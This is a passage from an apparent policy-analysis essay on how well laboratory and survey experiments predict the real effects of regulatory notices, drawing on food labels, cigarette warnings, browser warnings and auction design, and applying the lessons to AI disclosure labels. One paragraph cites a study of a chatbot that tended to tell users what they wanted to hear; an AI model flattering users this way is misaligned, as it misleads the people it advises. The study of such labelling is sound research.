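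In *The Effect of Front-Of-Package Nutrition Labelling on Product Composition*, Bauner and Rahman (2023) used difference-in-differences and found that French products launched or altered after France adopted Nutri-Score had better grades than those introduced before it. The study covers what companies offered, not what people bought or ate.

Simple arithmetic shows why recipes could matter more than shoppers' choices. If a share s of what people buy improves by r points on the nutrient score, and nobody changes their shopping, the average basket improves by

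s × r.

If companies improved the recipes of a tenth of what people buy by 1.42 points, the average basket would improve by 0.142 points. That is as much as Nutri-Score achieved through shoppers' choices in the trial, and it would also reach people who never look at the label. So even if the trial measured shoppers' responses exactly, it could have left out half or more of the label's effect.

An experiment on companies might have given some warning of this. In accounting, Fuller asked financial executives how they would respond to a proposed audit rule, and companies later changed their reports in the direction he found. A similar study could have given food developers a product just short of a B and asked whether they would change the recipe, shrink the label or leave the scheme.

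Nutri-Score is also voluntary in Germany, and some companies dropped it from certain products. After the countries that run the scheme tightened its criteria, PepsiCo removed the label from soft drink brands including Pepsi and Mountain Dew but kept it on Lay's and Doritos, according to Trade Magazin's *Stricter Nutri-Score Criteria Prompt Exit of PepsiCo, Danone, Alpro and Others*. Danone removed it from Actimel and Alpro but not from Activia.

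Companies can also be selective about labelling from the start. *Uptake of Nutri-Score during the first year of implementation in Belgium* (Vandevijvere, 2020) found the label on only about 10% of products, and 56% of those had an A or a B. In France, participating companies and brands accounted for over 60% of food sales by volume by January 2026, according to Santé publique France. On 22 October 2026, the National Assembly voted 63 to 62 against making the label compulsory on packaging, according to ExpectPatient's analysis of the debate, *Ont-ils voté ce qu'ils ont dit ?*

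Whether partial labelling does harm depends on how shoppers interpret a package with no grade. People tend to believe an unlabelled image more when other images have AI labels. With food, it would be more useful if shoppers treated a missing grade as a bad one, because that would put pressure on companies to join. Dubois and colleagues found no effect of Nutri-Score on sales of unlabelled products. But their range runs from about 53 fewer to 49 more purchases per 1,000 shoppers in an average category, so they could have missed a shift more than twice as large as the gain among the healthiest products. The trial also took place when almost nobody in France had seen the label. Shoppers who have since learned to expect a grade may be more suspicious of a package without one.

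## How good were forecasts for cigarette warnings, browser warnings and auction rules?

Like France with its food labels, Canada tested designs before it made tobacco companies print gruesome pictures on cigarette packs in January 2001. Canada's researchers mainly measured which packs caught people's attention, whereas the French researchers measured what people put in their baskets.

*Global Health Warnings on Tobacco Packaging* (Gospodinov and Irvine, 2004) describes the studies that the health ministry commissioned. Interviewers asked focus groups how they would probably react to different messages and pictures. One firm studied how much of the pack the warning should cover and recommended 50%, up from 35%, which the government adopted. In another study, people chose the more striking pack from pairs of mock packs, and researchers used the choices to work out which picture, wording and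 type size mattered most. None of these studies measured smoking, so none could forecast how many people would quit.

Experiments elsewhere also rarely measured smoking. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants in total. Picture warnings beat text warnings on 20 of 25 psychological outcomes, but only one experiment, with 56 participants, had measured smoking itself.

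### Warnings on smokers' own packs

The first large trial to fill that gap came 15 years after Canada's rule, and after an American appeals court had blocked a similar one. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) recruited smokers in California and North Carolina. Each week for four weeks, participants brought in the cigarettes they were about to smoke, and staff stuck labels on the packs. A random half of the participants got picture warnings covering the top half of the front and back, and the others got one of the existing text warnings on the side.

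During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of the text group. The 95% range for the difference is about 2 to 10 percentage points.

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer trial in San Diego with daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Participants bought their cigarettes through the study's website and received them in their usual packs, plain packs, or olive packs with Australian picture warnings. The table compares the picture group in each trial with the group that had ordinary American warnings.

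| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,149 | 357 |
| Length | 4 weeks | 3 months |
| Thoughts or intentions of quitting, on a 4-point scale | 2.7 with pictures, 2.5 without | Rose by up to 0.60 with pictures, 0.34 without |
| Had stopped smoking by the end | 5.7% with pictures, 3.8% without (no cigarettes for 7 days) | 5.5% with pictures, 4.7% without (no cigarettes for 30 days) |

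Strong and colleagues found that the warnings made people think more about quitting but had no clear effect on whether they quit or how much they smoked. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference between the groups either. The effect in the first trial may fade within three months.

The second trial was too small to show that. A trial would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in quitting from 3.8% to 5.7%, but Strong and colleagues had only 118 with picture warnings. Their range for the effect on quitting runs from a fall of two thirds to a tripling. Participants also still bought about half of their cigarettes elsewhere, in ordinary packs. The evidence on consumption is a little stronger. People with picture warnings cut down by 0.2 cigarettes a day more than the others, and the range excludes an extra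 reduction of more than about two. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a 2023 trial with Marlboro smokers, also found no difference in the number of cigarettes smoked.

The choice of participants probably matters too. About 26% of the smokers in the first trial had tried to quit in the month before it began, whereas the second trial excluded people who were ready to quit. A warning may prompt people who are already thinking about quitting to try, but have little effect on everyone else.

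The first trial has its own weaknesses. Participants reported their own smoking, earned up to $200, and could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Quit attempts in the text group rose from 26% in the month before the trial to 34% during it, a bigger change than the difference between the two groups. The weekly questions about smoking may have prompted some of those attempts. Both groups answered the same questions, so this does not undermine the comparison between them, but it makes the 40% a poor forecast of what smokers would do without the questions.

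Brewer and colleagues also found that the pictures made people more afraid and led them to think and talk more about quitting, but did not make them think smoking was more likely to harm them. Because the pictures changed behaviour without changing that belief, a ministry that tested them only by asking people how dangerous smoking is would have concluded that they didn't work.

### Smoking rates after the warnings arrived

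The trial can be turned into a rough forecast for a whole country. If p is the share of adults who smoke and q the extra share of smokers whom the warnings persuade to stop for good, the smoking rate falls by

p × q.

If 25% of people smoke and an extra 1.9% of smokers quit, as in the trial, the smoking rate would fall by about half a percentage point. The fall would be smaller because many people who stop for a week start again, though years of exposure to the warnings and teenagers never starting would make it larger.

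An effect of this size is hard to detect in national statistics. Gospodinov and Irvine compared Canadian surveys from the six months before the warnings and the five months after, and found no discernible effect on the smoking rate. They had 20,176 respondents, about a quarter of whom smoked. A simple before-and-after comparison with that many respondents would usually miss a fall of less than about 1.7 percentage points, so their finding is consistent with the trial. They found weaker evidence that people who still smoked were smoking less.

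Studies covering longer periods found much larger effects. *The effect of graphic cigarette warning labels on smoking behavior* (Azagba and Sharaf, 2013) used Canadian survey data from 1998 to 2008 and estimated that the warnings cut the odds of being a smoker by 12.5%. That would lower a 25% smoking rate to about 22.6%. But the study had no comparison country, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from whatever else reduced smoking in Canada over those years.

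Jidong Huang, Frank Chaloupka and Geoffrey Fong did use a comparison country, the United States, and concluded that picture warnings like Canada's would have cut the American smoking rate by 12% to 20%. The US Food and Drug Administration had also used Canada's experience to assess its own warnings in 2011, and estimated a fall of about 0.4%. *Are Graphic Warning Labels Stopping Millions of Smokers?* (2018) re-examined the larger estimate and argued that it might be spurious, partly because smoking might not have followed parallel trends in the two countries without the warnings. The larger estimate is also hard to reconcile with the trial, because it implies that six to ten times as many people would quit or never start smoking as the trial's figure does.

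Huang and Chaloupka later worked on a broader study that found a much smaller effect. *Global Evidence on the Association between Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels and Cigarette Smoking* (Ngo, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) used data from 63 countries between 2007 and 2014. After adjusting for prices and other factors, countries with picture warnings had smoking rates 0.9 to 3 percentage points lower than countries without them, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers compared each country with itself over time, the estimated fall shrank to 0.1 points. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of 0.8, so it still includes the half-point fall that the trial suggests.

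Australia's figures come closest to the trial's. In December 2012, the country introduced larger picture warnings and banned branding on packs at the same time. *Addendum to Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* (Chipty, 2016), a report for the government, estimated that by September 2015 the two changes together had cut the smoking rate by 0.55 percentage points beyond the existing trend. The trial's result would mean a fall of about 0.3 points from Australia's 2013 rate of 16.4%.

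The resemblance may be partly luck. Australian packs had carried pictures since 2006, so smokers there went from one picture warning to a bigger one, while the trial compared pictures with text. In the main report, *Tobacco Plain Packaging PIR* (2016), Chipty treats plain packaging and the bigger warnings together because the data cannot separate their effects without restrictive assumptions. Apostolou's news report, *Study finds Australia's tobacco plain packaging has not reduced smoking*, says other researchers found no fall in smoking five years after the change, but that many experts disagree with them. Freeman (2025) reports that the smoking rate had fallen to 11.1% by 2022–23, but taxes and a long downward trend account for an unknown part of the fall.

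The experiments therefore seem to have predicted the direction of the effect correctly, and nobody has shown that they got the size wrong. A stronger conclusion about size is unlikely, because the best trial predicts an effect about as large as the noise in national surveys.

Trials lasting a few weeks also cannot show how long a warning stays effective. Tobacco in Australia's *The impact of graphic health warnings in Australia* reports that attempts to quit and calls to the national helpline increased after new warnings appeared alongside advertising campaigns, but also reports signs that the warnings were losing their effect. Australia introduced a third set in 2025.

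### Browser warnings that people ignored in the laboratory

When a web browser connects to a secure site, the site proves its identity with a digital certificate. If the browser cannot verify the certificate, it warns the user, because somebody may be intercepting the connection. The user can then turn back or continue. Almost nobody would turn back without a warning, so the share of users who turn back after seeing one is a fair measure of its effect.

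In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) tested browsers' security certificate warnings on 100 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Each participant saw a warning from one of three popular browsers or one of the researchers' own two designs. Between 55% and 100% of participants ignored the existing warnings, depending on the browser, according to Computerwoche's *Security certificate warnings don't work, researchers say*. Fewer participants ignored the new designs, though many still did. Sunshine thought that people did not understand what the warnings meant, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pop-up Insecurity*.

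*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome had collected from real users on more than 25 million warnings.

| Setting | Type of warning | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, three browsers | Unverified certificate | 55% to 100% |
| Real use, Firefox | Unverified certificate | 33% |
| Real use, Chrome | Unverified certificate | 70% |
| Real use, Firefox | Malicious software or fake site | About 10% |
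| Real use, Chrome | Malicious software or fake site | About 25% |

Two thirds of Firefox's certificate warnings made people turn back, whereas in the laboratory even the most effective of the three browsers' warnings had stopped fewer than half of the people who saw it. Researchers who took the laboratory result as a forecast would have concluded that warnings hardly work, and Akhawe and Felt urged security experts to stop dismissing warnings. Chrome's figure for certificate warnings, however, was within the laboratory's range. People seldom ignored warnings about malicious software and fake sites, but the laboratory study had not covered that kind, so this does not show that its result was wrong.

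One cause of the gap is that people in a laboratory have more reason to continue past a browser warning. A researcher has asked them to look something up, and turning back means failing the task. They may also assume that a university would not send them to a dangerous site, and an infection would affect somebody else's computer. At home, the risk is their own, and they can often find the same information on another site.

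Browser companies also redesigned the warnings between the two studies, making them more prominent and more laborious to click through, so part of the improvement may come from better designs. This would support the laboratory's other conclusion, that design matters a great deal. The difference between Firefox and Chrome in real use supports it too, although the two browsers have different users, and Firefox could remember a site that someone had accepted. It would then show that person no warning on later visits, which lowers Firefox's figure.

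Chance could also account for some of the gap. The 100 people were spread over five warnings, so about 20 saw each one. If 11 of 20 people ignore a warning, the rate is 55%, with a 95% range of about 33% to 77%. Firefox's rate in real use is at the edge of that range.

Unlike a food label, a full-page browser warning gets attention both inside and outside the laboratory, but laboratory participants had no reason to obey it. A regulator therefore cannot assume that every laboratory result is too optimistic. A test of a warning about a chatbot's errors could also understate the warning's effect if participants lose nothing by accepting a wrong answer.

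Even in real use, the share of people who continue is an imperfect measure of success, because many certificate warnings are false alarms. *Improving SSL warnings*, a presentation by Felt, a member of Chrome's security team, lists causes such as site owners' mistakes, wrong computer clocks, antivirus software and public Wi-Fi login pages. Someone who continues to a site with a badly configured certificate may have made the right decision. As with warnings about AI errors, the value of heeding certificate warnings depends on how often they are justified, and neither study could show how many of the people who turned back had been in danger.

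### Auctions with paid bidders

Governments also use experiments to design auctions, such as those for radio frequencies or permits to emit carbon dioxide. The rule being tested is a procedure that sets who may bid, when, and what the winners pay.

Researchers cannot hand out real mobile phone licences, so they use induced value, a method that the economist Vernon Smith helped to develop. They assign each participant a value for an item and pay each buyer the difference between that value and the price. Suppose two permits are for sale, and the researchers assign three bidders values of $10, $7 and $4 for a permit. Everyone submits one secret bid, the two highest bidders win, and both pay the highest losing bid. If all three bid their assigned values, the first two win, pay $4 each, and take home $6 and $3 in cash.

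The second bidder might instead bid $3, hoping to lower the price. Then the third bidder wins a permit that is worth less to them, and the permits create $14 of a possible $17 in value. This share, which economists call efficiency, is 82%. The researcher can calculate it exactly because they set the values, whereas in a real auction only the company knows what a permit is worth to it.

*Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) describes how experiments like this shaped the first large American auctions of licences for mobile services, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran in the 1990s. Researchers used the experiments to compare broad sets of rules while the FCC was still deciding, and to test the auction software. They also drew on what they had learned in the laboratory when they helped to manage the first sales.

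Bidders in the real auctions then used tactics that surprised the FCC. Some raised a bid by far more than the rules required, to scare off rivals. Others kept their right to bid later by bidding on licences they didn't want, or punished a rival by driving up the price of its licence. In 1997, the FCC moved to fine one company, Mercury PCS, $650,000 for using the final digits of its bids to signal its strategy to competitors. According to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, an account of a review by Porter and Smith, such behaviours "had been observed many times in laboratory experiments". The FCC responded with new rules to curb the tactics and speed up the sales, but it did not test those rules first.

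Porter and Smith are experimental economists, so they have a stake in this conclusion, and finding a tactic in old experiments after the event is easier than forecasting it. Still, the experiments had shown what kinds of bidding the rules would allow. People bidding for money under a set of rules have a reason to look for weaknesses in them, whereas an experiment with a mock audit report measures only how investors react to one page.

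### A market for carbon permits

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of states in the north-eastern United States, limits carbon dioxide from power plants by requiring them to hold a permit, called an allowance, for every ton they emit. The states planned to sell most of the allowances, though governments had usually given such permits away. They commissioned a team from the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), the University of Virginia and the California Institute of Technology to recommend an auction design, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment (2008).

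The team published its results as Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2007), *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission Allowances*. It first tested several likely formats in the laboratory, including sealed bids and auctions in which the price rises until few enough bidders remain. RGGI chose sealed bids with a single price for all winners, like the example above, and set the first sale for 10 September 2008, as Giberson reported at the time in *Rggi Picks Uniform-Price Sealed-Bid Auction Design for First Regional Co2 Auction*. RFF's *How should emissions allowance auctions be designed* describes RGGI's first design as "largely consistent" with the team's advice.

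Experiments on auction rules should carry over to real markets better than experiments on notices. Participants face the rule itself, with money at stake, and like a power company, they choose a number and submit it. Inattention is not a problem either, because a company that spends millions of dollars on allowances will have someone study the rules. Each session also produces the outcomes the regulator cares about, a price and a list of winners, so researchers don't have to guess whether a change in understanding will change behaviour.

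Researchers testing AI notices cannot get the same advantage just by paying people for correct answers. Bo and colleagues paid a small bonus for each correct answer, which gave people a reason to check the chatbot's advice. People have less reason to check in ordinary use, and the notice is meant to make up for that. A bonus could make people more careful with or without the notice, and so hide part of its effect.

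Auction experiments fix the number of bidders, whereas a real auction may attract two companies or twenty. Real bidders can also hire advisers, meet one another between sales, and gain or lose more money than a laboratory could pay out.

The experiments also take the value of an allowance as given, and in RGGI the problem was that allowances were worth too little. Burtraw, Holt and colleagues report in *Expanding the Toolkit* (2017) that prices had often been low since the programme began in 2009, which led the states to adjust the design at their first review. By 2017, the states were considering a minimum price for some allowances. In the example with three bidders, halving every value would halve the price to $2, but the same two bidders would still win, so the auction would have worked perfectly by the experiment's standard. But a cheap allowance gives a power plant little reason to cut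 its emissions. The price depends on how many allowances the states issue and how much the plants need to emit, and a laboratory experiment cannot measure either.

Low prices are therefore no evidence against the format chosen through laboratory experiments. There is also little direct evidence for that choice, because RGGI ran only one format, so nobody can compare its prices with those a rising-price auction would have produced.

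## Why do effects shrink, vanish or reverse once a rule is in force?

Unlike an auction experiment, an experiment on a notice usually differs from the eventual rule in several ways at once, and even modest differences can add up to a bad forecast. For a notice that works by informing people, a rough model is

effect of the rule = share of people exposed × share of those who notice × effect on those who notice × what remains after habituation and offsetting.

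Habituation is the weakening of people's response to something they meet again and again. Offsetting is whatever people do afterwards that undoes part of the change. Suppose everyone in an experiment reads a chatbot notice, and it raises the share who check an answer by 10 percentage points. In practice, 80% of users might get the notice, 40% of those might read it, and half of the effect might remain after a few months. The rule would then raise checking by

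10 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.6 points.

The forecast would be six times too high, although none of these numbers is extreme.

### Attention in the laboratory and in the shop

The French supermarket trial is a good case for trying out the model, because the researchers measured noticing as well as purchases. In the Grenoble laboratory, Nutri-Score had improved the average basket by 2.65 points. Dubois and colleagues point out that those participants had looked through the same catalogue without labels only minutes earlier, so the labels probably stood out. In the supermarkets, 48% of shoppers said they had noticed the labels. If only they had responded, and as strongly as the people in Grenoble, the effect would have been

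2.65 × 0.48 ≈ 1.27 points.

This forecast is still nine times the trial's result of 0.142 points and four times the top of its range, 0.31 points, so noticing alone does not explain the gap.

The calculation leaves the other two factors at 1. That is right for exposure, since the 0.142 points cover only products that carried a label, but it ignores habituation and offsetting. It also assumes that everyone in the laboratory noticed the labels, that shoppers who missed them did not respond, and that shoppers who noticed them cared no more about nutrition than other shoppers. The last assumption is probably false, and correcting it widens the gap. If the 48% who noticed the labels would have improved their baskets by 4 points in the laboratory and everyone else by 1.4, the laboratory average would still be 2.65, but the forecast would rise to 1.9.

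"Noticing" is also an imprecise measure. Interviewers asked whether people had seen a label on some products, and a shopper who saw one label and never looked again could truthfully say yes. For inattention to explain the whole gap, shoppers would have had to pay attention to the label on only about 5% of the occasions when it could have mattered. That is possible, but nobody measured how often they did.

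Another part of the gap comes from how much the products on sale differed in nutritional quality. Nutri-Score's estimated effect was largest for fresh prepared foods, at 0.275 points, and there was no improvement for bread. Prepared foods vary widely, but most breads are similar, so a shopper who wants a healthier loaf has little to switch to. This variety accounted for 90% of the differences in the label's effect across the four categories, though four is a very small sample. Even for prepared foods, the forecast of 1.27 would be between four and five times too high. A chatbot notice has the same limitation if users who doubt an answer have nowhere better to look.

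The effect on those who notice also depends on what researchers measure. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Labels disclosing this tendency made people rate the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A regulator who put the change in ratings into the model would forecast an effect on behaviour that the experiment did not find.

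### Imaginary bills and watched shoppers

People in the British credit card survey made only imaginary payments, which probably helps explain why the rise it forecast did not appear on real bills in the American app. But the problem can also occur when the stakes are real, as in Grenoble, where participants had to buy some of the food they chose.

One remaining difference is that the Grenoble participants knew researchers would examine their baskets, while the supermarket shoppers did not know anyone was studying their choices. Dubois and colleagues cite research showing that people can choose food very differently when someone is watching. The design in Grenoble may have made this worse, because people who shop once and then receive the same catalogue with labels can easily guess what the experiment is about. The control group also shopped twice but saw no labels, so it had much less to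 guess, and comparing the two groups does not remove the effect of guessing.

A researcher's presence can also make a notice seem less effective than it is, as in the browser experiment, where heeding a warning meant failing the task.

### Seeing the same notice again and again

Most experiments on AI notices last one sitting, but under a rule people see the same notice for years. The closest evidence on the effect of this repetition comes from computer security. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, ran a field experiment with permission warnings and found that users heeded them substantially less over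 three weeks. Among users whose warnings changed in appearance, compliance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

In an example with invented numbers, a notice changes what people do by 10 points the first time they see it, and the effect falls by a fifth with each further exposure. By the tenth exposure the effect is about 1.3 points, and over 50 exposures it averages 1 point. An experiment that shows the notice only once would measure a 10-point effect.

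Researchers may not need years to detect habituation, the decline in people's response to a warning they see repeatedly. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, tracked people over a five-day week and concluded that single-session studies can validly substitute for longer ones. They studied security warnings, which typically interrupt people. People may stop noticing a line of small print under a chat window sooner. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers with 52 respondents, leaves habituation to future research.

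A notice can also become more effective over time, because people have to learn what it means. Almost everyone in France now knows Nutri-Score, but fewer than half of the shoppers in the trial's stores had noticed it. The Texas payday warning, which borrowers saw before every loan, was still associated with lower lending over its first six months.

### Other people

The people in an experiment may differ from the people the rule covers. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues report that only 6.7% of the cardholders invited to the British credit card survey took part. People who answer a survey about their card may well think about it more than most cardholders do.

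In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed 123 randomised trials of nudges with more than 20 million participants. Nudges had little effect where almost nobody in the control group did what the nudge encouraged. The effect grew as the control group's rate rose to about 30%, then levelled off and declined. Nudges seem to work best on people who are already half willing, and a group that is firmly opposed or already convinced has few such people.

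The same team had run two trials of text messages reminding patients of UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, to get a COVID-19 vaccination. The first reminder raised the share of patients vaccinated at UCLA Health within four weeks by 2.8 percentage points. The second, sent to patients who had still not booked, raised it by 0.8 points. Both reminders had a larger effect on people who had recently had a flu shot, and little or no effect on people in counties that leaned Republican.

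The cigarette trials may show the same pattern, since the pictures clearly changed behaviour only in the trial that included smokers who were ready to quit. Rules on companion chatbots may face the same difficulty. The users who most worry legislators are probably among the least willing to log off, so volunteers with no attachment to a chatbot would be a poor guide to how the rules would affect them.

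### Behaviour that cancels the change

Saccardo and colleagues also found that the effect of the first reminder depended on where and when they counted vaccinations.

| What the researchers counted | Extra vaccinations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within four weeks | 28 |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 10 |
| Over eight weeks | 0.5 (not clear of chance) |

Most of the extra patients at UCLA Health would have got the vaccine elsewhere or a few weeks later. Earlier protection is valuable in a pandemic, but the result in the first row would have been almost useless to a ministry that wanted to raise the total number of people vaccinated. Similarly, British cardholders paid more by direct debit but less by hand. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues note that automatic enrolment has also raised savings contributions less in the long run than early studies suggested.

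An AI notice could have the same fault. If a label on one company's chatbot drives users to a competitor that ignores the rule, the first company's records will make it look as if people heeded the notice.

Companies also respond to a rule, and an experiment on users misses those responses. When the Canadian province of Quebec raised the minimum credit card payment to 5% of the balance, card debt fell and stayed lower, but access to credit cards fell too, according to research that Guttman-Kenney cites. An experiment that asked existing cardholders about a higher minimum would have missed people who could no longer get a card. Company responses can increase a rule's benefit, as when French food producers improved their recipes, or reduce it, as when a company gives a chatbot a warmer voice to make up for the disclosure.

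Multiplying an effect by shares between 0 and 1 can shrink it but cannot reverse it. A reversal needs something that pushes the other way, such as offsetting behaviour that outweighs the original change, or an effect on things the notice does not reach. For example, labelling only some AI-generated images makes people trust the unlabelled ones more. A forecast needs a separate term with the opposite sign to capture this, and an experiment that labels every image implicitly sets that term to zero.

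### Trials that nobody publishes

A forecast can also start too high because it relies on published studies, and researchers tend to publish studies that found an effect. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with trials run by two American nudge units, which are teams that use behavioural research to improve government services. On average, the journal trials increased the behaviour they encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, and the units' trials by 1.4. Both sets measured what people actually did, so this gap adds to any loss of effect between the laboratory and the field.

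Trial size explains much of this shrinkage. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that the typical treatment group had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. The typical journal trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. By the usual formulas, such a trial has to find an effect of at least 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, that happens only when luck makes the effect look three times as large. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten trials with no significant result, so most of the trials in journals are ones where luck inflated the effect.

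In the final version, they attribute about 70% of the gap to this selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since the units mostly sent letters and emails while academics more often dealt with people face to face. Saccardo and colleagues find that, even after allowing for publication bias, differences in people's motivation and in how broadly researchers measured the outcome also help explain the gap. The split depends on the statistical model, but under any of these explanations the published average is not a sound starting point for a forecast.

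Experts also overestimated the effects. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect in the units' trials, the median forecast was 4 points, nearly three times the actual average. People who worked on nudges in practice came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

A regulator can create the same bias within a single study by testing many versions and adopting the one that scores best. Suppose ten wordings of a refund notice all raise the share of people who check an answer from 10% to 12%, and 1,000 people see each one. Because of chance variation, the highest-scoring wording will show a rate of about 13.6% on average, an apparent effect of 3.6 points. Once the rule is in force, the effect will drop back towards 2 points, even if nothing else goes wrong.

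### How often the laboratory and the field agree

The largest set of pooled comparisons between laboratory and field effects is in Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, which took 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, according to The Psychologist. The field effect went in the opposite direction in 30 of the 217 comparisons, about one in seven, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Large laboratory effects held up better in the field than small and medium ones.

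Laboratory research on workplaces predicted field results best, and social psychology had the most reversals. Mitchell suggests that workplace researchers do better because they try to reproduce the real setting in the laboratory, whereas social psychologists try to evoke the same feelings by other means. Showing people a working chatbot is closer to the first approach, and asking them to imagine one is closer to the second.

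In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) re-analysed 21 pairs of laboratory and field experiments in the social sciences. When they ranked the effects by size, the laboratory and field rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Because chance errors in each experiment lower a correlation, they also estimated the ordinary correlation without those errors. They published a figure of 0.80, which the later *Errata* correct to 0.73. Even if the effects were measured perfectly, then, the laboratory results would account for only about half of the variation in the field results.

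A high correlation also doesn't show that laboratory and field effects are similar in size. If every field effect were a tenth of its laboratory counterpart, the correlation would still be 1. The effects of the French food labels in the two settings were closely correlated, yet they were 17 times smaller in the field. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of five nudges likewise found that hypothetical versions predicted the direction of effects more reliably than their size.

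Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, explain why direction should carry over more easily. Using a framework by Falk and Heckman, they write an outcome as

Y = f(X₁, X*),

where X₁ is the thing under test, such as a notice, and X* is everything else that affects the outcome, such as attention, money and habits. For the size of an effect to carry over, the notice's effect must not depend on X* at all, and it must grow in proportion to the notice's strength. For the direction to carry over, a stronger notice must always push the outcome the same way, and no difference in X* between the two settings may reverse that.

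The multiplication model meets the weaker condition as long as no factor is negative. It never meets the stronger one, because the share of people who notice a label is part of X* and changes the size of the effect. The mock juror experiments failed even the weaker condition, because changing the uncertainty of the disputed figure, which is part of X*, reversed the effect of the auditor's warning.

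### Which cases get written up

These cases are not a random sample. Coppock and Green warn that researchers pair laboratory and field studies ad hoc, and that selective reporting may distort the correlation between their results. The same applies to the regulatory cases. A supermarket trial that finds a seventeenth of the laboratory effect makes a striking paper, but a survey that comes within a point of its field trial may never be published. That would make experiments seem less accurate at predicting a rule's effects than they are.

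Other kinds of selection may make experiments look more reliable than they are. Researchers who add an online experiment to support a field result, as Wang and Liang did with Kickstarter projects, have less reason to publish the experiment if the two disagree. Companies also decide which field trials happen, as British lenders did with the credit card screens.

We cannot tell from the known cases what share of forecasts fail. Effects do not always shrink. Firefox's certificate warnings, for example, worked better in real use than laboratory tests had suggested.

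Claims that something can happen are safer, because one sound case is enough to support them. The direct debit trial showed that a large change in what people choose can leave their debt unchanged, and that holds even if many similar trials turned out differently.

The gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points is also fairly safe from this problem, because the government units kept a record of every trial they ran, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials for their design, not their results. The gap shows how far published averages can mislead, although the two groups tested different nudges. The evidence that experiments usually get the direction of an effect right is weaker. Several separate collections support that claim, but most of their comparisons don't involve notices, and because of selective publication the true rate of reversals could be higher or lower than one in seven.

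## How should an experiment on an AI rule be designed to predict well?

Suppose a regulator has to choose one of three labels for realistic fake videos: "AI", "AI-generated", or "AI-generated, may be misleading". It wants to know which will work best once every platform has to use it. A large sample will not help if the experiment measures the wrong outcome or shows people an unrealistic feed, so the regulator should choose the outcome and design the feed before it decides how many people to recruit.

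### Choosing the outcome

The regulator should first write down what the label is for. "Transparency" is too vague, since any legible label provides it. Suppose the label is meant to reduce belief in events that never happened without reducing belief in real footage. The experiment should then measure what people believe about the event.

Measuring a different outcome, even one that sounds similar, can change which rule a regulator chooses. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI-generated images with labels at three levels of detail. More detail made the labels seem more transparent, but people engaged with the posts just as much. A regulator who asked only which label seemed most transparent would pick the most detailed one without learning how it affected people's beliefs.

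In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users a series of posts and asked whether the events in the pictures had actually occurred. This question fits the aim better because people can answer it without knowing how the picture was made.

The regulator should also record whether people noticed and understood the label, so that it knows what to fix if the label fails.

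### Labels, gaps and mistakes in one feed

The experiment needs four groups, three that each see a different label and one that sees no label. Comparing the first three groups with the fourth shows whether any of the labels is worth requiring.

All four groups should scroll through the same mixture of real and fake videos, because people judge a label partly by what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of a person or of an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human-written and AI-written ones. The same paper notes that many label experiments use only human-made material, so they cannot compare a correct label with a wrong one.

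In the German experiment, each person saw six real photographs and six pictures generated or altered with AI. In the two groups with labels, three of the six AI pictures were labelled. Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by about a fifth as much. By the formula for partial labelling, c / (b + c), labels therefore start to lower average belief in AI pictures once about one in six of those pictures is labelled. But the researchers tested only one level of coverage, in a survey that took about ten minutes.

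The invented results below show why the choice depends on the mixture. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of people who believe the event happened, compared with the group that saw no labels.

| | "AI" | "AI-generated" | "AI-generated, may be misleading" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos with the label | −6 | −10 | −14 |
| Fake videos without it | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| Real videos that carry it by mistake | −4 | −8 | −20 |
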